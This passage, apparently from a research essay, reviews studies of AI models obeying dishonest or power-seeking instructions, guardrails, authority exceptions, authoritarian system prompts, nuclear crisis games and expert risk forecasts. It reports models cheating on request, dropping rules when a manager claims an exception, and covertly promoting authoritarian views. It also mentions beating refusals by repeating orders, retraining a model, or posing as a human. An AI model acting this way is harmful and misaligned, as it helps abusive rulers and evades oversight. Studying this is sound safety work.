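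The later studies used written instructions to compare human helpers with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the die-roll version, 390 people wrote the instructions and 975 others acted as helpers, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. People did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But when the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, 42% of the humans complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The difference remained when each kind of helper received the instructions written for the other.

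In a second game, helpers reported earnings that were subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross, so cheating had an obvious victim. Compliance with fully dishonest instructions fell to 26% among humans and 61% for GPT-4, which still complied more than twice as often as people did.

### Did guardrails help?

Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails (added instructions that discourage bad behaviour) on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm are unfair. Another stated that false reports of a die roll are dishonest, and the strictest banned such reports. The researchers put each message either in the operator's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request.

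The flat ban at the end of the user's request worked best, but even it did not always eliminate cheating. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to dissuade. The researchers suggest that newer models may have cheated despite the warnings because their developers had trained them more heavily to please users.

The most effective guardrail in the study was a prohibition at the end of the request, which a ruler who wants a crime committed will leave out. Background instructions would be more useful if an independent supplier controlled them, but in an army's own system the ruler's staff would probably write those too.

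All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the compliance rates are not evidence about the models that governments can buy now. The results of the experiments on people should stay relevant for longer.

### Orders from a manager

Newer experiments have looked at whether AI systems defer to authority. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, a rule to follow under varying circumstances. Some models obeyed the rule however gently it was worded, while Grok and DeepSeek largely stopped obeying when the wording was weaker than a command. But compliance collapsed in all the models when a manager claimed to authorise an exception.

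The finding is a problem for any plan to restrain a ruler by giving an army's AI a list of rules, because an unlawful order from the top will nearly always be presented as an authorised exception. The experiment shows that a rule needs to state who, if anyone, may waive it. Systems that accept a manager's exemption in an office, where doing so is often reasonable, might still refuse an exemption from the laws of war.

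*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one AI agent make an unsafe request to another. The second agent complied more often when it had the lower status. However, some of the "unsafe" requests were trivial, such as telling a dirty joke.

*PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 study that put language models through Milgram's experiment. GPT-3 and GPT-4, playing human participants, followed instructions to give a stranger increasingly strong shocks. This is weaker evidence of machine obedience than it sounds, because the researchers had asked the models to imitate people, and Milgram's results are so well known that a good imitation would obey.

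### Requests for power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) tests something closer to the danger of AI-enabled coups. The researchers wrote 576 requests for help in changing who holds power, in settings from workplaces and markets to government, and sent them to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The requests fell into three types, and the researchers added a comparison group of requests that models often refuse for other reasons.

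| Request | What the user wants | Average refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | To make somebody else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | To gain power by taking it from somebody else | 23.6% |
| Comparison | Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often. The refusal rate for power grabs was also about six percentage points higher than the rates for self-empowerment and for disempowering others added together. The models therefore seem to respond to something about taking power from others beyond one person's gain and another's loss.

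The scale of the power grab affected refusals even more. The models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. That pattern is better than the reverse for anyone worried about dictators, but the average model still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

On power grabs, the researchers found no clear difference between the treatment of a newcomer and that of a user who was already dominant. When all three types were combined, refusal did rise slightly with the user's standing. A safeguard against tyranny ought to lead to refusal much more often when the user is already dominant.

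Each test consisted of one message and one answer, so it measured only a model's first response. A persistent user could rephrase the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. The researchers also switched off reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, because they wanted to measure immediate biases. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching it on reduced refusal on average. The main figures therefore probably understate how much help determined users would get in practice.

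However, the requests themselves probably lowered the refusal rate, because none specified a method and the researchers excluded harmful or illegal means. AI systems would probably refuse a request to deploy troops against a parliament more often than a request for advice on gaining control of an institution. The 41.3% therefore does not measure the share of coups that AI systems would refuse to join.

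The 24 models also refused requests from AI agents more often than the same requests from humans. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-related request. In an AI workforce where systems pass instructions to one another, this might add some resistance to such requests. It might also give an agent, or the person running it, a reason to pose as a human.

### Developers' rules on seizing power

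Some developers have written rules for these cases. Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's rule that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's rule that its models should not erode participation in civic life.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic gives much the same reason for concern as Forethought. It wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious person might, even if Anthropic itself makes the request.

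The word "illegitimate" is hard to apply. A head of government can declare an emergency, cite a friendly court's ruling and accuse opponents of attempting a coup. A model that sees only the documents its operator supplies may have no way to tell whether an order is legitimate. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so a specialised military model might follow different rules. Because written rules show only what a developer intends, tests such as *PowerBench* are still needed to find out how closely models follow them.

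### Instructions from whoever runs the system

A ruler can have more control over an AI model than an ordinary user does, because a government that operates its own AI service can write the system prompt, the background instructions that a model receives before any user's message. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested how easily such instructions could make models promote authoritarian views.

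The first tests covered 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, which were given no special instructions. They included questionnaires designed for people, 120 situations with a choice of actions, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political subjects. Many models agreed with authoritarian statements in the questionnaires but seldom promoted such views in the writing tasks, where the estimated rates were mostly between 1% and 8%. Models from authoritarian countries did no worse than the others.

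The researchers then added a system prompt telling the model to secretly promote authoritarian viewpoints. Fifteen of the 17 models became more authoritarian, and the increase was very large in the realistic tasks. Of the other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to comply, and YandexGPT 5 still answered much as before, for unknown reasons.

This test covers opinions and propaganda, so it doesn't measure whether a model would help to arrest or kill anyone. It is most useful for showing that seeing most of these models behave democratically in ordinary use reveals almost nothing about what they would do for a dictator or another operator with bad intentions. Claude Haiku 4.5 is evidence that a developer can build in some resistance.

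### AI in nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 put AI models in charge of nuclear decisions or alongside the person in charge. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival national leaders in 21 crisis games. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and declared an intention, which could be false. Random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

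*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times.

| | Payne's games | Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark |
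|---|---|---|
| The model's role | National leader facing a rival | Adviser answering one question |
| Nuclear threats or signals | In 93% to 100% of a model's games | 8% to 22% of a model's escalation answers |
| Nuclear use | Tactical weapons in 64% to 86% of a model's games | Under 2% of any model's escalation answers |

"Tactical" weapons are meant for the battlefield. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents pushed its already extreme choices further.

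Part of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of results comes from how they were counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each turn, it would do so in about 28% of games of that length. A large gap remains, and the choice of models can't explain all of it, because both studies tested GPT-5.2.

The rest probably comes from the situation. Payne gave each model an opponent, a reputation to protect and something to lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. A game that somebody has to win may encourage this, and a model playing a risk-taking leader is partly doing what the researcher asked. But leaders in real crises also face deadlines and rivals, so testing a model with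 a single calm question may make it look safer than it would be as a crisis adviser.

Jensen and colleagues report a combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use that ranges from 8% to 23% depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, so the models rarely recommended nuclear attacks. The average was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual strategies. No people answered the same scenarios, so we don't know whether experts would have been more cautious.

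The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader looking for support could keep asking until the software gave the answer they wanted, whereas human advisers, who also change their minds, would remember being asked before.

Nobody ordered the models to attack in either study, so neither tests obedience. The results are more relevant to whether models are willing to attack. A leader who already leans towards a nuclear threat might meet less resistance from an AI adviser than from a worried general, particularly if the deadline is close.

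### Replacing a reluctant human

None of the published experiments described here gives a soldier and an AI system the same order to kill and compares what they do. The closest are the die-roll and tax games, in which AI systems obeyed more than twice as often as people. That ratio can't safely be applied to mass murder, because developers train models to refuse violent requests, and the models in *PowerBench* refused more as the number of people affected grew. People are less likely to refuse harmful orders than we might hope, since most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed and between 44% and 69% of military respondents said they would help to destroy a city.

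Average refusal rates matter less for machines than for people, however, because a ruler can choose which machine to use. Across all the requests in *PowerBench*, the strictest model refused about 35% and the most permissive about 1%. A ruler who wanted obedience would choose one of the most permissive models, and every copy of it would be equally obedient. Armies also select people for obedience, but they can't copy their most obedient officer.

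The ruler can also repeat an order that a model refuses. If a model refused a criminal order 90% of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is about 88%. A government with its own copy of the model could also retrain it until it stopped refusing. Dismissing a human officer who refuses takes longer and warns everyone else.

AI would best restrain a ruler if the model kept refusing harmful orders despite both persuasion and hostile instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's response to the authoritarian prompt suggests that a model can do this, at least to a limited extent. But such a model would restrain only a ruler who could not alter or replace it, and a powerful state can usually find another supplier or build one that refuses less.

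Automation could also make the remaining humans more obedient. Fewer colleagues would be present to refuse first, and seeing others refuse was one of the strongest influences on volunteers in Milgram's experiments. When volunteers only helped while somebody else pressed the switches, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. An officer who only approves targets that software has selected, for a weapon that software will fire, is in much the same position.

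## Expert surveys and forecasts

Researchers can't measure the probability of human extinction by experiment, so they ask people to estimate it. They usually ask specialists in the relevant danger and "superforecasters", people who predicted political and economic events unusually well in past contests. The two groups often disagree widely, and researchers haven't asked them exactly the question that the argument about rulers raises.

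### A Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts can revise their own. Anonymity keeps prominent people from swaying the rest, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements that come only from misreading them.

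In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

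The study covered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies take cost-effective measures. The percentages below are the average chance experts gave to catastrophic harm.

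| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Mass harm from what an AI system can do, whether through misuse, an AI with the wrong goals or a malfunction |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | People using AI to make or use weapons, including malware |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | AI concentrating power and resources, which increases inequality |
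| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | A race in which developers or states release unsafe systems |

Only the weapons row is entirely about deliberate misuse, and it includes lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools as well as states. A disaster in which AI helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows, so adding them together would count some disasters twice. Competitive dynamics mostly concerns accidents that rushing makes more likely.

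The definition of power centralisation mentions inequality but not killing, even though the term sounds closest to the argument about rulers. One expert justified a high rating by pointing out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index make up 38% of its value. That is a reasonable worry about markets, but it has little to do with whether a dictator could order a massacre.

### What counted as catastrophic

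Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable in any of eight other areas. In the area of democratic norms, for example, the threshold was "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is 1,200 times as high.

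The financial threshold is much easier to reach. Over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and some experts believed that AI-assisted cyberattacks and scams already cost more than that. Another noted that the threshold would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore the chance of meeting either threshold, not the chance of a million deaths, and the published totals don't separate the two.

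Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results this way, because the risks are probably correlated and they did not ask experts about the combined risk. Still, 85% would be far easier to believe if many experts had financial losses in mind than if they were all imagining a million deaths.

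Averages can also make a panel look more worried than most of its members are. If 80 experts out of 100 say 5% and the other 20 say 80%, the average is 20% but the median, the middle answer, is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report averages and found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known forecasts that separate catastrophe from extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds.

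In the tournament, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction was any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for the period to 2100. The totals for all causes come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the results.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
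|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimates of extinction risk are six to eight times the superforecasters'. Only 13 nuclear experts took part, so recruiting a few different people could have changed their median a lot.

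Forecasters who thought nuclear extinction very unlikely pointed to possible survivors in the Arctic, on isolated Pacific islands, and in the southern hemisphere, which a war between great powers would probably hit less. This agrees with the physical research on how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. Others gave more weight to nuclear winter. Forecasters also disagreed about which past events to count when setting a starting probability. Some counted two hostile uses of nuclear weapons since 1945, some counted one, and others counted none because neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki killed 10% of humanity. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate tenfold or more.

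In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that months of argument changed neither side's views much, even though both sides had incentives to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else would be. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. That may be right, but someone could also believe, without contradiction, that AI will be safe for a few years and very dangerous later.

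### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045

The Forecasting Research Institute later studied nuclear war in more detail. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The median superforecaster said 1%. Members of the public, who answered a shorter survey, said 10%.

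These forecasts can replace the invented yearly chances in the probability models. Spread evenly over 21 years and nine nuclear-armed states, the experts' 5% comes to about 0.03% per ruler-year, and the superforecasters' 1% to about 0.005%. The chance of such a catastrophe over a century would then be about 22% at the experts' rate and 5% at the superforecasters' rate, compared with 59% at the illustrative rate of 0.1%. Part of that risk comes from accidents and false alarms, which a ruler does not choose.

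Williams and colleagues did ask about this distinction. They wanted to know how likely each of three kinds of nuclear explosion was before 2030, leaving out tests:

- Deliberate: a country attacks on the basis of accurate information. The median expert said 1% and the median superforecaster 0.5%.
- Inadvertent: a country wrongly believes it is under attack and fires back. Experts said 1.3% and superforecasters 0.1%.
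- Accidental: safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without orders from the leadership. Experts said 1% and superforecasters 0.05%.

Superforecasters therefore thought a deliberate attack was by far the most likely of the three, while experts thought all three were about equally likely. A deliberate explosion would quadruple experts' estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, but an accidental one would not change the median forecast. Some forecasters thought an accident would reduce the risk by frightening governments into action.

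The survey also covered six policies, including ending the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack. The two clear favourites were a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by 25%, and reviews of safeguards against accidental or mistaken use, which would cut it by 20%. Together, these two would cut the risk by 40% if their effects multiply. The median expert expected all six policies together to halve it, so the other four, including the end of sole authority, would add fairly little. This is some evidence that nuclear experts see a president's unchecked power as a smaller problem than confusion and error, although this arithmetic would understate each policy's effect if the effects overlap.

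### Breaking a forecast into factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the century to 2120 at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from AI that escapes human control. The Forecasting Research Institute compared other nuclear estimates for roughly the next hundred years, which range from 0.005% to 1.58%, though they cover slightly different outcomes.

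A figure like 1 in 1,000 is easier to judge in two parts:

P(extinction) = P(war) × P(extinction given war)

If the chance of nuclear war were 30% per century, Ord's estimate would imply a second factor of about 0.33%, or 1 in 300. If the chance of war were 10%, the second factor would be 1%. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate is too low can specify whether they think war is more likely than 30%, or that a war would have more than a 1 in 300 chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse. Since Ord's figure includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, the factor for extinction alone would have to be smaller.

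The 30% is an example, but experts have given similar numbers. In a 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median nuclear expert gave a 29% chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. At a constant rate, that is about 50% per century, which would lower the second factor to 0.2%. But "war" has to mean the same thing in both factors, because a single bomb on a battlefield is much more likely than an all-out exchange and much less likely to cause human extinction.

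For the tournament's nuclear forecasts, the same division implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in 15 would lead to extinction according to the experts (0.55% divided by 8%), and about one in 54 according to the superforecasters. The experts thought a catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and nearly four times as likely to lead to extinction if it happened. The two groups therefore disagree more about the consequences of a nuclear catastrophe than about its likelihood, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that nuclear winter may explain this. Dividing medians is a rough method, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

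It is better to ask about the steps directly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that did this by asking about the first use of a nuclear weapon and the escalation that might follow.

### Anchoring and the choice of respondents

People who have no firm idea of a probability tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. Since the answers changed that much with the question, respondents can hardly have had an estimate before they were asked.

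Specialists also saw anchors, though they should be less easily swayed by them. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. In the Delphi study, experts saw everybody's previous answers, and the form kept their own in place unless they changed them. Answers could therefore converge in later rounds without any new evidence. The form also had experts divide 100 points among five boxes, which may tempt people to put a few points in each. This might help explain why all 24 risks, including toxic content, had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5% even with mitigations.

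Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Delphi study recruited partly through a self-nomination form, and only 20% of the experts it invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Its experts rated only the risks they specialised in, so 80 people rated power centralisation and 68 rated competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may be unusually worried.

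People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a survey of specialists in a risk is partly a survey of people who were already worried about it. This doesn't prove that the experts are wrong, because they may have had good reason to worry.

### No track record on extinction

Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill covers periods of one to six months, whereas the tournament's main questions ran for 78 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already described forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for this subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Nobody could check a forecast of 0.074% per century, or about 1 in 1,350, without data from more than a thousand similar centuries.

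Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all shorter-term questions whose answers are now known. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, which would be right about extinction every year until it happened.

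Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. The tournament's forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI figures are best treated as out of date. When asked to suppose that AI matching human abilities would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. Underestimating how fast AI would improve does not prove that they underestimated its danger, but it removes one of their reasons for thinking the risk was low.

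The scores were also no help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to believe, because accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones.

Because nobody can score forecasts about the distant future, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. This encourages them to think carefully about which evidence others will find persuasive, but it can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

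### The question that nobody asked

None of these surveys asked how likely it is that a ruler, or a small group with unchecked power, will deliberately use technology in a way that kills everyone. Most sort dangers by technology, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a nuclear weapon killed somebody and much harder to establish who intended what, especially after a war that has killed the people who gave the orders. More specific questions would also make the surveys longer. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad because experts already had to rate so many combinations of risks, scenarios and victims.

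The tournament question closest to this topic asked which country would be first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed rival or its ally by 2030. Both groups thought Russia was the most likely, with superforecasters putting the probability at 1% and experts at 1.87%. But these forecasts cover both a president's considered decision to attack and a response to a false alarm. Forecasters also said they were unsure about the limits on a single leader's ability to launch nuclear weapons for irrational reasons.

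The 23% estimate of extreme power concentration has the opposite gap, because it doesn't cover whether the rulers kill anyone. The Delphi study's 21% doesn't measure the risk that rulers will destroy humanity, because the forecasters were answering a different question. The tournament's 3% for extinction from AI doesn't measure that risk either, because it includes extinction caused by AI that acts against everybody's wishes.

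The nuclear figures are more useful because they set an upper limit. Deliberate use by a ruler is one of several routes to nuclear extinction, so anyone who accepts the experts' 0.55% for all routes must give this one a lower probability. The survey by Williams and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much lower. Deliberate attacks made up about 30% of the explosions that experts expected before 2030, and about 77% of those that superforecasters expected. Applying these shares to each group's extinction forecast gives about 0.17% (1 in 600) for the experts and about 0.06% (1 in 1,750) for the superforecasters.

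The calculation combines two surveys of different people about different periods. A deliberate war might well kill more people than an accidental one. The calculation also counts every deliberate attack as a ruler's decision, which is roughly true of nuclear weapons because so few people can order their use. The method won't work for AI or engineered diseases, because none of these surveys includes an estimate of the share of such disasters that a ruler would cause on purpose.

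## Whether the argument favours building AI faster

If a few rulers can already start a war that kills billions, waiting for better technology is dangerous too, and some people conclude that the world should build AI faster. They make three independent arguments: that AI would shorten humanity's exposure to background risk, that democracies have to build advanced AI before autocracies do, and that fear of extinction itself leads to dangerous central control.

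### Fewer years in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the exposure argument its most careful form. Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm. In their model, the hazard rate is the chance per year that human activity causes an existential catastrophe, and it depends on how advanced technology is. The chance that humanity never causes one is

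P(survival) = e^(−X)

where X is the hazard rate added up over all future years. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain sooner or later, whatever the pace of progress. If it does fall far enough, humanity has to pass through each dangerous level of technology only once, and faster progress means fewer years at each.

Stopping is the worst choice in this model. A world that stayed at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

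Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard rate to fall because people spend more on safety as they get richer. An extra purchase means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and a rich society has more to lose. So the hazard rate first rises, as people adopt dangerous technologies, and later falls, as they give up more consumption to control them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. The curve leads to lasting safety only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer.

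In the paper's worked example, the hazard rate is 0.1% today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ahead by a decade of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the rush added more than about 0.7 points of risk, the jump would make survival less likely.

The model assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version, objected that fear of being conquered can make countries spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are. This objection is especially strong when applied to the argument about rulers. The United States built up a stockpile of more than 30,000 nuclear warheads in the 1960s, when it was richer than any country had ever been.

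*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the model describes an economy with humans still in charge. If AI systems with fixed values take over before anyone notices the danger, people may be unable to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down could reduce risk if policy failed for long enough, but they think the failure would have to be large.

### Danger from the pace itself

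In the model so far, danger comes from having a technology. Developing it can also be dangerous, as when a new AI system escapes control the first time somebody switches it on. Economists call the first kind of danger state risk and the second transition risk, and acceleration affects them differently.

Suppose that humanity passes through a stretch of technology twice as fast as before. It spends half as long there, but the danger per year may rise. If the danger per year grows with speed raised to the power z, doubling the speed multiplies the total danger by 2^(z − 1):

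- With z = 0.5, the total falls by 29%.
- With z = 1, it stays the same.
- With z = 1.5, it rises by 41%.

Nobody has measured z for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good policy makes it easier for acceleration to reduce transition risk, but this result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can cover several experiments. The assumption is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. The two conclude that the effect of acceleration on transition risk is ambiguous.

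Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out the distinction between risk per year and risk per step. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article that cites the model, says that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to risk. This is right if each year adds risk. But if the risk comes from each step, the ten steps are equally dangerous at either speed, or more dangerous at the faster one if haste makes people careless.

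2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, tells executives that risk "is outrun", not eliminated by waiting. The newer version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), makes the narrower claim that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping for ever, but it doesn't show that the safest pace is faster than the present one.

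Many people who worry about AI don't want to stop growth. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* observes that they mostly want to spend a larger share of resources on safety. That would flatten the risk curve instead of getting past its peak faster.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks instead how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, and he says the risk figure is made up. In the model, society chooses how long to run the AI, and there are no other dangers that AI could remove.

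The resulting rule is to keep developing AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is ten. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. How long that value takes to reach ten depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma).

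| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in all three cases is not to use the AI at all. Changing an invented number from 1% to 2% can therefore change the model's result from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to accepting none. The model is more useful for showing that money alone is a weak reason to accept much risk when γ is 2 or more, because even unlimited wealth would then make people only somewhat better off. Jones makes one large exception, which is that people could reasonably accept far more risk if AI also helped them live much longer, because they would be risking lives to gain longer lives and not just money.

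*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations were given no weight. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

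That would be about $300 billion a year for the United States. Toby Ord estimates that the whole world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. His figure leaves out a lot, such as the cost of obeying safety rules, but the gap is so wide that governments can hardly be following the sensible policy that the growth model assumes.

### A break-even for one year

A simple calculation brings out what the exposure argument needs. Let b be the background risk of extinction per year, and r the share of it that advanced AI would remove. If AI arrives a year sooner, humanity gains one year of lower background risk. Arriving sooner is therefore safer only if

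added risk from haste < b × r

If b is 0.1% and r is 50%, the limit is 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. The table shows the limit for different values of b, with r held at 50%. The last four rows use forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, spread evenly over the 78 years they covered.

| Background risk counted | b per year | Most that haste may add |
|---|---|---|
| A pessimistic illustration | 1% | 0.5 points (1 in 200) |
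| The main example | 0.1% | 0.05 points (1 in 2,000) |
| Experts, all causes except AI | about 0.04% | 0.02 points (1 in 5,000) |
| Superforecasters, all causes except AI | about 0.008% | 0.004 points (1 in 25,000) |
| Experts, nuclear weapons only | about 0.007% | 0.0035 points (1 in 28,000) |
| Experts, deliberate nuclear attack only | about 0.002% | 0.001 points (1 in 90,000) |

The "except AI" rows subtract one median forecast from another, which is a rough method. The last row uses the earlier rough estimate of 0.17% for extinction through deliberate nuclear attack. It is the most relevant row because it covers only the danger that present rulers pose on purpose. On these figures, that danger is a very weak reason to build AI faster.

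Whether building AI faster would break the limit depends on how dangerous AI is. In the main example, if the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, an extra year of safety work is worth the wait if it cuts that risk below 9.95%. If the risk is only 0.1%, the extra year would have to halve it, and hurrying might well be safer. Someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless can therefore favour building it faster without inconsistency.

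*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies a similar trade-off to the decision of when to launch AGI. In its model, it is better to wait as long as safety improves faster than background risk accumulates. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

The value of r is at least as uncertain as b. AI might help governments avoid wars, monitor arms treaties and defend against new diseases. But it might also shorten compliance chains and make coups easier, in which case r could be negative for the part of background risk that comes from rulers. If AI raised background risk by half instead of cutting it by half, its arrival a year early would add 0.05 points of risk in the main example, even if the developers took every possible care.

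### If the lives of people now alive count separately

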